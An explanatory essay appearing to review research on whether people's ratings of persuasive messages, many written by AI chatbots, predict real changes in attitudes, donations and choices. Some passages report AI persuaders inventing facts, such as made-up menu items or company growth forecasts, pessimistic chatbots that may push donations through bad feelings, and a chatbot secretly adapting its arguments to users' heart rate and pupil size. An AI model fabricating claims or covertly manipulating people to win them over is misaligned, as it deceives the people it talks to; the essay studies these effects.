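In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two reports about the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The two groups disagreed about which report was more convincing, with each choosing the one that supported its own view.

Prior agreement is a serious problem when researchers compare messages on opposite sides of an issue, since a high rating may only show that the raters already agreed with the message. A panel of people who favour gun control will probably rate an AI's arguments for gun control above its arguments against it, and could do so even if the arguments against would change more minds.

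When all the messages argue for the same thing, agreement should mostly raise every rating. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* provides an example, and also shows that the order may not be entirely safe. PSAs are public service announcements, and this one was a grim anti-smoking advertisement. Some people saw it alone, and others saw it with an added element meant to lift their mood. They then reported how far they accepted the message:

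| Average acceptance | Advertisement alone | With mood lift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 5.69 | 5.84 | +0.15 |
| Non-smokers | 6.52 | 6.37 | −0.15 |

Overall, non-smokers accepted the message more than smokers did, by 6.45 to 5.77. This difference of 0.68 is over four times as large as the effect of the mood lift in either group, but it would not affect the choice between the versions. The differences in the last column could, because smokers preferred the version with the mood lift, while non-smokers, if anything, preferred the other. If these averages are right, any panel with more non-smokers than smokers will choose the version that smokers like less.

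The evidence for a reversal is modest. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the difference among non-smokers could be due to chance. Acceptance is also not the same as quitting. Still, a reversal is plausible because smokers, unlike non-smokers, have a reason to be defensive about a frightening advertisement.

Agreement can also hide differences between messages by pushing ratings to the top of the scale. When the UNC researchers tested their scale on two samples of adults and one of adolescents, mostly non-smokers, at least 55% gave the highest answer to each statement for every message. Raters who give two messages the top score can't help show which is better. If 60% of a panel gives every message full marks and the rest prefer message A by half a point, A's average lead is only 0.2 points. The messages are still in the right order, but detecting the difference takes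 more raters.

Researchers can ask raters for their opinion before showing them the messages, then check whether sceptics and supporters rank the messages differently. This wasn't possible in the physiotherapy study because almost all its observers already thought well of physiotherapy. If the two groups rank the messages in the same order, their different levels of enthusiasm matter much less. If not, researchers should use the ranking of the people they want to persuade.

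### When raters know that AI wrote the message

People may also judge a message by its source. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Karinshak and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to write pro-vaccination messages. When people did not know the source, they rated these messages as better and more persuasive than real ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When labels showed the source, people preferred the CDC messages and reported less trust in those from AI.

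The labels therefore reversed the ranking of the two sources. Which ranking is the better guide to persuasion depends on what readers will know in practice. If a campaign has to disclose that AI wrote its messages, ratings without labels miss any effect the disclosure may have on the audience. Ratings with labels are more realistic in that case, but people may rate a message lower because they know AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

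In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labeling a message's author affects how much the message changes people's views. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned people to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, although almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

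The two studies are not enough to conclude that labels affect ratings but not persuasion, because they also differed in subject, AI model and source of comparison. One compared AI with the CDC, a familiar institution with a reputation on vaccines, and the other with an unnamed policy expert. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people rated the messages.

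Chang and colleagues measured ratings and intentions in the same people, which makes the two easier to compare. They recruited 480 smokers and showed most of them a 500-word message written by ChatGPT about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. Half of the messages were threatening and half were humorous. The researchers randomly attributed each message to either AI or a group of experts and writers. A control group read about how tobacco grows.

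Smokers rated the source as less credible when it was labelled as AI, 5.49 compared with 5.85 out of 7. The difference in perceived message effectiveness was not significant (p = 0.085), and intention to quit was practically the same (p = 0.969). The AI label therefore seems to affect people's opinion of the author most clearly, and to have less effect as the question gets closer to what they will do. With about 190 people for each label, though, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.29 standard deviations or more, so a small effect on intentions remains possible.

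The study also tested whether the AI label affected some types of message more than others. It found no interaction between label and tone for perceived effectiveness (p = 0.50), so there was no sign that the label lowered ratings of jokes more than ratings of warnings. This suggests that a label matters mainly when only one of the messages being compared carries it. In the physiotherapy study, every reply came from a robot, so any general dislike of robots should have lowered all the ratings about equally. In a study that compares a labelled chatbot with a labelled human, a similar dislike could lower only the chatbot's ratings.

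The control group is another reason to be cautious about ratings. Smokers rated all four kinds of anti-smoking message as more effective than the botanical essay that the control group read, but none of the messages significantly increased their intention to quit. Only about 96 people read the essay, so an effect of less than about 0.3 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed, and it remains uncertain whether the messages worked at all.

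### Would experts judge better?

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman and colleagues tested whether people who persuade for a living avoid some of these mistakes. They asked 1,524 people who work in politics and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages, and compared the predictions with the results of randomised experiments on the same messages. The experiments had about 67,000 participants in total.

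Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at recognising which messages worked. The public expected messages to have much larger effects than they did. Practitioners had less of this bias, but once the researchers allowed for it, their predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Expecting too much of every message does no harm if the aim is only to choose between them.

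A likely reason experience made so little difference is that campaign staff rarely find out which of their messages changed anyone's mind. They see who won the election, but that depends on many other things. Noise in the experiments doesn't explain the result, because it will have hidden some of the public's skill as well as the practitioners', as it does in studies of ratings.

Physiotherapists get quicker feedback, because they see whether a patient comes to the session. They might therefore be better judges of a robot's pleas than campaign staff are of political messages, and they would know more about reluctant patients than the average observer. But they see only how a patient responds to the words they chose, not how the same patient would have responded to different ones. Researchers would have to test physiotherapists' predictions in a randomised experiment before relying on them.

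## What happens when people rate an agent and also act on its advice?

Researchers can test the link between ratings and persuasion more directly by measuring both in the people an agent is trying to persuade. Vonschallen and colleagues did this in *Knowledge is power?*, published in June 2026. They varied the same three kinds of knowledge as in their observer study, but participants talked to the agent themselves and then made a choice.

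The agent, Charlie, was a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, with video clips of a robot's gestures alongside its messages. The participants were 113 people, mostly women and mostly living in Germany, who held 297 conversations with it. In each task, they divided a fixed amount of an imagined resource among three options. In the fitness task, for example, they divided six hours of training among cardio, strength and flexibility. The other two tasks were about nutrition plans and investments in fictional companies. Charlie then argued for whichever option had received the least, and the person could change the allocation.

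The researchers measured persuasion as a share of the largest increase the person could have made:

*persuasion effectiveness = (final allocation − initial allocation) / (total available − initial allocation)*

Someone who raises cardio from 1 hour out of 6 to 5 hours has added 4 of a possible 5 hours, which is a score of 80%. Someone who cuts cardio from 1 hour to none scores −20%.

People moved resources to the option Charlie recommended in 45.8% of conversations. The average shift was 8.6% of the maximum possible, or about 26 more minutes of cardio for someone who started with 1 hour.

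### People moved more when they liked the messages

After each conversation and just before the final allocation, people rated Charlie and its messages. The statements about the messages included "The messages were convincing" and several about whether the body language was lively or appropriate. Most people had three conversations, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across conversations. People tended to shift their allocations more after the conversations whose messages they rated higher (β = 0.380).

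This comparison within persons is more informative than a correlation across people, because a tendency to give high marks or follow any advice would apply to all three conversations and couldn't produce the result alone. The link is moderate, though, with attitudes to the messages accounting for about 14% of the variation in a person's shifts across conversations (the square of the coefficient).

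The link between people's ratings and their actions also compares people rather than messages. A person who already suspected they should stretch more may both like Charlie's case for flexibility training and move hours to it, much as smokers who want to quit tend to like anti-smoking advertisements.

People rated the messages after the conversation but before acting on the advice, which makes the link between ratings and actions harder to interpret. Some may have rated the messages as convincing because they had already decided to take the advice. Others may have noticed that they had just called the messages convincing and felt they ought to move something.

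To see what Charlie had actually done, the researchers coded 72 of the conversations, which came from 24 people. They then related the share of messages with a given feature to people's ratings of the message content and to their shifts. These coefficients (B) compare a conversation in which every message has the feature with one in which none does:

| Feature of Charlie's messages | Rating of message content, 1 to 7 | Shift in allocation, percentage points |
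|---|---|---|
| Generic arguments | −1.095 | −2.7* |
| Expressions of understanding | −1.405 | −7.9* |
| Compliments | +1.484 | +12.2 |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

A typical generic argument was that an option deserved more simply because it had received the least. People clearly rated such arguments lower, by 1.1 points, but the arguments' estimated effect on the shift was small (B = −0.027, or a loss of 2.7 percentage points). The data are too imprecise to establish a gap between rating and acting. In the main analysis, a one-point difference in attitude to the messages went with a difference of about 5 percentage points in the shift, so a 1.1-point drop should reduce the shift by about 6 percentage points. That reduction is within the 95% confidence interval for generic arguments, which runs from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

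Both measures were higher when Charlie paid compliments, but this doesn't show that flattery works. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that Charlie tended to compliment people when they agreed with it and to express understanding when they resisted, so a remark like "That sounds like a great plan!" may often have been a reply to someone it had already persuaded.

### Did a personality make Charlie more persuasive?

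Charlie's prompt always included its role and task. For some people, it also included a personality (extraverted, conscientious, calm, expressive, and assertive but respectful). For others, it included information about the user, including age, a score for how readily they conform, and transcripts of their earlier conversations. For a third group, it included details of the training plans, nutrition plans and companies. A few people got a combination of these additions. Each person kept the same version throughout, so this part of the study was between-subject.

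| Added to the prompt | Average shift | Difference from baseline, points | Total effect in the statistical model, points (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 6.4% | – | – | – |
| Personality | 10.3% | 3.9 | 7.3 (−1.4 to 15.9) | 0.099 |
| Information about the user | 11.0% | 4.6 | 8.7 (1.2 to 16.2) | 0.022 |
| Information about the context | 9.3% | 2.9 | 9.6 (0.2 to 19.1) | 0.046 |

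In the observer study, a prompted personality had the largest effect on how persuasive the robot seemed, but here it was the only addition whose total effect on the shift was not significant. The two results suggest that a lively personality impresses people who read a dialogue, while people who have to make a choice respond to relevant information.

The results don't support that interpretation. The three confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the average shift was larger with a personality than with information about the context. The researchers report a power of only 0.568 to detect the personality effect and call the result inconclusive.

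The model's totals are also two to three times as large as the plain differences between the groups, and one likely reason is double counting. For each kind of knowledge, the model adds a direct effect to an indirect effect that runs through people's attitudes. It estimates the last step of the indirect effect, from attitudes to the outcome, by comparing conversations held by the same person, but Charlie's knowledge differed only between people. The direct effect therefore probably already includes whatever the better attitudes contributed, and adding the indirect effect counts that contribution again. The direct effects alone are 3.1, 2.8 and 1.4 points for personality, user and context knowledge, and none of them is significant.

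The people who talked to Charlie also rated it, and their ratings did not favour personality either. Information about the context improved attitudes to Charlie most (β = 0.329), followed by information about the user (0.219), while the estimate for personality was smaller and not significant (0.181). These ratings already differ from those in the observer study, so even if the contrast between the studies were solid, it would not be a contrast between rating an agent and acting on its advice.

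Several differences between the studies could explain it:

- *The model.* ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the observer study's dialogues. GPT-4o-mini may behave like an extraverted, conscientious assistant without a prompt, and the coding showed only modest differences when Charlie had a prompted personality.
- *The information.* The observer study's robot brought up the benefits of physiotherapy whether or not the prompt listed them. Charlie couldn't know what was in a made-up nutrition plan, and without the details it sometimes invented them, for instance by recommending smoothies that weren't on the menu.
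- *The comparison.* Each observer read five dialogues and could notice that one robot was livelier than another. Each person who talked to Charlie met only one version.
- *The task.* A patient refusing physiotherapy has a reason to resist, while someone dividing imaginary hours has little to lose by going along.

One further analysis hints that an assertive agent could move people without their liking it more. The researchers doubted that ratings of body language made sense for a chatbot with video clips, so they tried a model without those ratings. In that model, a prompted personality had a significant direct effect on the shift (p = 0.035) but no significant effect on attitudes to Charlie or its messages. This is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study, but the model was one of four alternatives the researchers tried after seeing the data, and the total effect of personality still fell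 just short of significance (p = 0.055).

### How much of the shift was persuasion?

The reallocation task comes closer to measuring actual persuasion than a rating does, because it records a change in the person Charlie was talking to. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to do the extra hour of cardio or risk any savings. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would behave the same way outside the study.

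A bigger problem for the 45.8% and 8.6% figures is that everyone talked to Charlie. No group allocated resources twice without a persuasive conversation in between, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their allocation anyway.

Some people probably would have shifted anyway, in the direction that counts as persuasion. Charlie always promoted the option to which the person had given the least time, so any drift towards an even split looks like success. Someone who starts with 1 hour of cardio and settles on 2 hours of everything scores 20%, more than twice the average shift of 8.6%. If the people who didn't comply stayed where they were on average, those who did comply shifted by about 19%, which would bring the person in this example almost exactly to an even split.

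Chance can produce a shift in the same direction. Someone with no firm view might divide the six hours slightly differently each time. The option that gets the fewest hours the first time is likely to have received less than they would usually give it, so it will tend to rise when they answer again. This is called regression to the mean, and it would happen even if Charlie talked about something unrelated. The lowest option also has more room to rise than to fall.

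Some of the movement towards an even split may be persuasion rather than drift, because Charlie often argued for an even split. The researchers also rightly note that people tend to stick close to their first answer, so writing down an allocation before the conversation may have made them less likely to change it. The true effect of talking to Charlie could therefore be smaller or larger than 8.6%.

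The study excluded 27 people who completed it but never interacted with Charlie, some because of server problems and some because they skipped every conversation. If their final allocations exist, they would give a rough measure of how far people drift without an agent. People who skip conversations may be careless in other ways, so only those with server problems would make a reasonable comparison.

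Two other choices limit what the averages mean. The researchers first tried five topics on 51 people, using messages written in advance, and kept the three on which people shifted most, dropping donations and stress management. The outcome also counts any move towards Charlie's recommendation as a success, even if Charlie persuaded the person by inventing a growth forecast for a company.

These problems do little harm to comparisons between versions of Charlie, because every version promoted the least popular option and drift should affect them all alike. The researchers needed those comparisons to find out what makes an agent more or less persuasive. But the 45.8% is not a persuasion rate in Jun and Lee's sense, because it includes everyone who would have moved without Charlie.

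### Two agents talking to each other

An older experiment, *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018), used nearly the same method of promoting whatever people liked least. In it, 209 people rated how likely they were to watch each of three invented films. They then watched animated characters promote their lowest-rated film in a video of 60 to 90 seconds, and rated that film again. They did this for comedies, crime films and historical films.

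One character spoke to some participants, and two spoke to others. In a third version, participants watched one character try to persuade another. After giving their new film rating, participants also reported how persuasive the characters had been.

| | Reported persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | Average change in film rating |
|---|---|---|
| One character addresses the viewer | 2.882 | +0.285 |
| Two characters address the viewer | 3.028 | +0.413 |
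| One character persuades another | 2.969 | +0.604 |

People found the two characters who addressed them to be the most persuasive, but they changed their ratings most after watching one character persuade another. A plausible explanation is that when an argument is aimed at someone else, viewers may resist it less and may not think of it as having persuaded them.

Kantharaju and colleagues report, however, that the difference between the three versions was not statistically significant, and they describe the result as a tendency that needs testing with more participants. The ratings also matched actual change better than the headline result implies. In two of the three pairs of versions, the version rated more persuasive also produced more change. The exception was the pair whose ratings differed by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

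As with Charlie, everyone saw a persuasive video about their least favourite option, so some of the increase may be regression to the mean. At least 153 of the 209 people raised a film's rating at least once, but each had three chances to do so, and people who saw no video might have done so fairly often too.

The experiment also shows how easily a correlation between two ratings can be mistaken for evidence of persuasion. Credibility correlated very highly with perceived persuasiveness (0.92), and Kantharaju and colleagues conclude that a credible agent can be effective at changing behaviour. But both scores are opinions about the characters, and the correlation doesn't include the change in film ratings, which was the better measure.

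A health counselling experiment found a similar mismatch. Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent*, varied a virtual counsellor's animation, voice and drawing style. Natural animation and a recorded voice produced the most trust and credibility, but persuasion was highest when the counsellor moved least. They suggest that the animation distracted people from the message.

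### A more trusted chatbot, but not a better fundraiser

Two larger experiments on charitable giving tested almost the same thing. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people chat for three minutes with an optimistic or pessimistic GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. People decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate, then rated the chatbot. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 360 people, but also varied how authoritative the chatbots were and whether they appealed to emotion or reason.

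| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More trusted | Optimistic (p = 0.005) | Optimistic (p = 0.02) |
| Seen as more competent | Optimistic (p = 0.01) | Optimistic (p < 0.001) |
| Raised more money | Optimistic (p = 0.08) | Pessimistic (p = 0.05) |

The ratings came out the same way both times, but the donations did not. In the 2025 experiment, people gave an average of €5.42 to the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 to the pessimistic one. Genç and colleagues call this a disconnect between trust and behaviour, which seems too strong for that experiment alone. The 60-cent difference was in the same direction as trust, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 cents in favour of pessimism to €1.37 in favour of optimism.

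The 2026 experiment is a better example, because the less trusted chatbot raised more. It also shows how misleading an individual-level correlation can be. Across people, a one-point increase in trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and a one-point increase in perceived competence with €0.92 more. A chatbot's pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. Anyone who used the correlations to choose a chatbot would have expected the pessimistic ones to raise about €0.55 less per person. O'Keefe illustrated this problem with invented scores for three messages, and something similar seems to have happened here with real scores.

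The pessimistic chatbots did lower people's mood, but the evidence that they raised donations is weak. The p-value was borderline, the effect was small, and the eight chatbots taken together did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). Genç and colleagues urge caution, but they also suggest that pessimistic chatbots may make people feel bad and so push them to donate to feel better. They propose the term "affective dark patterns" for this.

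Together, the two experiments suggest that the chatbot's attitude makes little difference to donations, since the effects are about the same size but in opposite directions. If donations varied as much in 2026 as in 2025, the true difference could still be about 50 cents either way, based on the combined data. That range only just excludes the 55 cents that trust and competence would predict. The experiments are a good reason not to judge a fundraising chatbot by how much people trust it, but they don't prove that trust is irrelevant.

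The 2025 experiment also included a case where ratings and donations agreed. Before the conversation, some people saw a cheerful AI-generated picture of a polar bear with cubs, some saw a distressing one, and some saw no picture. People who saw no picture reported the most empathy with the charity's cause and gave the most, and on both measures they were significantly higher than people who saw the distressing picture. The pictures had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot.

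So donations tracked the rating about the animals rather than the one about the chatbot. This makes sense, since a donor can distrust a fundraiser and still want to help. But the pattern isn't a reliable rule. In the 2026 experiment, empathy was the strongest predictor of donations across people, but it did not differ significantly between the chatbots. People also reported their empathy after donating, so those who had just given €8 may have concluded that they cared a lot about wildlife.

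The donations have the same weakness as Charlie's hours of cardio. The researchers gave people a virtual €10, and people could not spend what they kept. In the 2025 experiment, people also had to divide another €10 between the wildlife charity and their own favourite charity, so giving more to the wildlife charity meant giving less to one they cared about. The chatbot's attitude made no significant difference to how they divided the money (p > 0.1).

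### When ratings and attitudes rose together

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites the charity experiments as a reason to measure ratings and attitude change separately. In the paper's own study, the two measures mostly agreed.

In one study, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot about opinions they held, on subjects such as education and social media. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations. In two of them, the researchers passed these measurements to the chatbot and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

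While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 with sensing and 2.33 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing. They moved at least one point towards its side in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. Choosing the version with the higher ratings would therefore have meant choosing the one that changed more minds.

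The agreement is useful evidence because the researchers compared two versions of an agent and measured attitudes before and after each conversation. But this is one comparison from a small study, and the difference in ratings was unusually large. Ratings are more likely to identify the more persuasive version when the difference between them is large, as O'Keefe found with pairs of messages. The study also doesn't show that the chatbot could read emotions. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, but this change in style may have come from the instruction to adapt as well as from the measurements.

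Even the better-rated chatbot had an average rating below the midpoint of the scale, yet people moved towards its position in about half of the conversations with sensing. However, one participant whose view hadn't changed said, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid", but already had a very strong opinion.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, the average persuasiveness rating fell from about 3 to about 2, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points. How far people moved towards the chatbot's position showed no corresponding drop (p = 0.99). People may have thought worse of a chatbot that had secretly monitored their bodies but found its arguments just as persuasive. This would fit the studies of AI labels, in which knowing the source affected opinions of the author more clearly than it affected persuasion.

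But the revelation always came halfway through, so it coincided with other changes over the session. By the third conversation, people had used up two of their chosen topics and had more practice arguing with the chatbot. The ratings fell suddenly at the halfway point instead of declining gradually, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other order effects. With 24 people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate drop in attitude change. Wei and colleagues say that separating these explanations would take a study that tells some people about the sensing and leaves others unaware.

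## Which claims about AI persuasion rest on ratings?

Researchers use the word "persuasive" both for AI messages that people rated highly and for messages that changed what people thought or did. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) relied on observers' guesses about whether a reply would make the person who wrote a toxic comment more civil. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion by the answers people gave in a quiz that paid them for being right.

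Two especially common claims are that AI is more persuasive when it tailors a message to the reader and that AI persuades better than people do. The evidence for both includes ratings and measured change. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, people rated political adverts that did or didn't suit their personality. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals by AI and human writers. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate with GPT-4 or another person, and Bai and colleagues (2025) tested written messages about public policy.

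| Study | Participants | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warning people that they are being microtargeted* | 666, 432 and 669 | Rating of adverts, 1 to 5 | Targeted adverts 2.68 to 2.84, others 2.47 to 2.65 |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Rating of appeals, 1 to 7, and donations | First study: AI 5.09, humans 4.84 (rating) |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Three raters for each of 100 pairs | Which reply is likelier to change the poster's view | AI's reply in 83% of pairs |
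| Salvi and colleagues | 300 in each of two comparisons | Change in agreement after a debate | 81.7% higher odds with GPT-4 given personal information than with a human |
| Bai and colleagues | 600 and 1,008 | Support for a policy, 101-point scale | AI and human messages about equally effective |
| Liu and colleagues | 888 quiz takers | Quiz answers | 67.5% agreed with Claude, 59.9% with human persuaders |

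The participant numbers for Salvi and Bai come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which lists them for their comparisons of AI with humans.

Studies are easy to misclassify. Liu and colleagues cite Bai's study as an example of measuring how people feel about an AI's argument, but Bai and colleagues measured people's support for the policy itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also studied effects on political attitudes, and Cima and colleagues cite that study as evidence that larger models are not necessarily more persuasive.

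### Does tailoring work?

Much of the evidence for tailoring comes from ratings. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that people rated messages ChatGPT had tailored to them as more persuasive than generic ones. The microtargeting study found a similar effect for real political adverts from Facebook. The researchers recruited people with high or low openness to experience, a personality trait, and used a language model to estimate which adverts would suit them. People rated the matching adverts 0.15 to 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. A pop-up warning that an advert might be microtargeted lowered its rating by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, which the researchers suggest is a concern for laws that rely on transparency, such as the EU's AI Act.

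They defend their use of ratings by citing the trial of vaping advertisements. They also point out that their scale includes the statements "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad", which they count as measures of attitude and intention. They cite O'Keefe's finding that attitudes and intentions are a good guide to which message works better.

But that finding is about people's attitudes to what a message recommends. Somebody can like an advert for a political party and still dislike the party. The statement about clicking describes an intention and may well predict clicks, but clicking on an advert is different from voting for the party. The warning result has the same problem, because people may find an advert just as well written after a warning and still be more careful about believing it. The researchers acknowledge that warnings might reduce clicks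 or shares without changing the ratings.

Results are more mixed in studies that measure changes in people's views. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from using a language model to tailor political messages. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the other person, but its advantage was much smaller without that information. The 81.7% in the table is an increase in odds, and the corresponding increase in probability is smaller. If 30% of people changed their minds after debating a human, 81.7% higher odds would mean that about 44% did so after debating GPT-4.

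Caffier and colleagues recorded ratings and donations from the same people, so their experiments show whether the two lead to the same conclusion about tailoring. Each participant saw six short posts on one page, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. Participants rated the posts and could divide a real bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a quite different person. In the second experiment, the results were:

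| Type of post | Average rating, human posts | Average rating, AI posts | Share of bonus donated per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.40 | 4.94 | 11.1% |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.53 | 4.93 | 13.7% |
| Tailored to someone else | 4.44 | 4.55 | 11.0% |

AI posts tailored to the reader were rated no higher than generic ones, and AI posts tailored to someone else were rated lower. But posts tailored to the reader raised nearly a quarter more in donations than generic posts, while those tailored to someone else raised about as much as generic posts. The donation figures combine AI and human posts, but the effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between the two.

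This is a good example of ratings missing an effect on behaviour, but the effect needs confirming. In the first experiment, posts tailored to the reader did not raise significantly more than generic posts. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, but in the second, the human writers wrote tailored posts only for people like themselves. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the human posts or from chance.

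### Is AI more persuasive than people?

Ratings and donations agreed much more closely on whether AI or people wrote the more persuasive posts. The first experiment compared GPT-4.5 with 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science, and the second with 164 members of the public competing for a $10 prize. AI posts got higher ratings and more money in both. They received 14.2% of the bonus per post in the first experiment, compared with 12.7% for human posts, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second.

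The ratings made AI's lead look bigger than the donations did. In the first experiment, AI led by about 0.16 overall standard deviations in ratings and 0.08 in donations. In the second, it led by 0.21 and 0.13. Caffier and colleagues report a larger rating difference for the first experiment (d = 0.23), probably because their model accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Donations are an imperfect measure too. Participants were giving away money the researchers had just offered them, and they saw all the appeals side by side. A better post could therefore shift money from the other five charities without making anyone give more. No group saw only the charities' names, so we can't tell how much any of the posts increased giving.

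#### Replies on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is useful for studying persuasion because its users publicly credit replies that change their minds. Dönmez and Falenska paired 100 of these replies with replies that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same posts, and asked crowdworkers which was more likely to change the poster's view. A majority chose the AI's reply in 83 cases.

The human commenters persuaded the posters, but the posters never saw the AI's replies. The crowdworkers may be right that the AI would have done even better, but the study can't show whether they are. Some of the human replies may also have contributed little to the persuasion, because the researchers counted all of a successful commenter's earlier messages in the same exchange.

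Two findings cast some doubt on the crowdworkers' choices. In 42 cases they took different views of the two replies, and in 37 of these they chose a reply they agreed with. Their preference for AI was also about the same whether or not its reply conveyed knowledge, even though conveying knowledge was one of the two features of human replies most strongly associated with changing someone's mind.

OpenAI has used the same forum to evaluate its models. People graded replies by models and humans for persuasiveness, and in early 2025 OpenAI reported that models including o1 and o3-mini ranked at around the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. But most human replies on the forum change nobody's mind. In the political posts that Dönmez and Falenska analysed, only 7,254 of 864,890 comments, or about 0.8%, counted as successful. Many of the others were probably not serious attempts to persuade, but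 a reply could still be better than 90% of the human ones and have very little chance of changing anyone's mind.

#### Replies to toxic comments

Cima and colleagues had a language model write replies to toxic political comments on Reddit, giving it different amounts of information about the conversation and the commenter. Observers rated how likely each reply was to make the commenter more civil and to restore civility to the wider conversation. Replies that used both the conversation and the commenter's earlier comments could score higher than generic ones, but several other ways of adding context lowered the ratings.

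A field experiment by Bär and colleagues measured what happened after AI replied to hateful posts. Replies adapted to the post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. The experiment and the rating study used different systems, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a platform that chose adapted replies because observers preferred them could end up with more abuse.

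#### Quiz answers with money at stake

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues is stronger evidence that an AI can be more persuasive than people, because it measured what the quiz takers did. They answered ten questions with two options each, some of them while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

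Someone who ignored the persuader would still agree with it about half the time, because it was equally likely to argue for either answer. The 67.5% agreement with Claude therefore reflects about 17.5 points of influence, and the 59.9% agreement with human persuaders reflects about 10.

A control group took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of answers right, so we can calculate persuasion rates as Jun and Lee define them. Here the rates are shares of answers, and they assume that the persuader led nobody to reject the answer it recommended.

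| | Correct answers | Change from control | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 41% |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points | 26% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points | 22% |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points | 11% |

Claude swayed more answers than the human persuaders did, both toward correct answers and toward incorrect ones. However, most quiz takers aren't strongly attached to their trivia answers, and deferring to a partner who sounds well informed can be sensible. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Its lead started at 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it when it was wrong.

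The result may not apply to every model. In a follow-up, agreement with DeepSeek v3 was not significantly higher overall than agreement with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

The human persuaders were also ordinary participants recruited online. The 2026 donation experiment is a harder test because it compared AI with professional canvassers, and AI did better. The 2026 petition experiment is better evidence that AI can get people to act at all, because it included a control group.

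### Does the "no difference" result depend on ratings?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Only two of the 12 comparisons use ratings, both from Karinshak and colleagues' study of vaccination messages. The others measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. There are probably so few partly because the researchers excluded within-subject studies, and rating studies often have each person judge every message.

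The researchers classified the two ratings as "attitude" outcomes, so they did not separate them from measured attitudes. They also tested whether the result varied with the AI model, the format and the topic, but not with the type of outcome. Their published figures allow a rough check, though. In their model with all three factors, an interactive conversation with GPT-4 about health has an effect of 0.442. Using a single message instead lowers this by 0.494, and using GPT-3 instead of GPT-4 raises it by 0.219. The predicted effect for single health messages by GPT-3 is therefore

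*0.442 − 0.494 + 0.219 = 0.167*

The vaccination messages are the only ones of this kind, so AI's average lead in the ratings was probably about 0.17. Using the more precise overall estimate of 0.023 and giving each comparison equal weight, the average of the other ten is

*(12 × 0.023 − 2 × 0.167) / 10 = −0.006*

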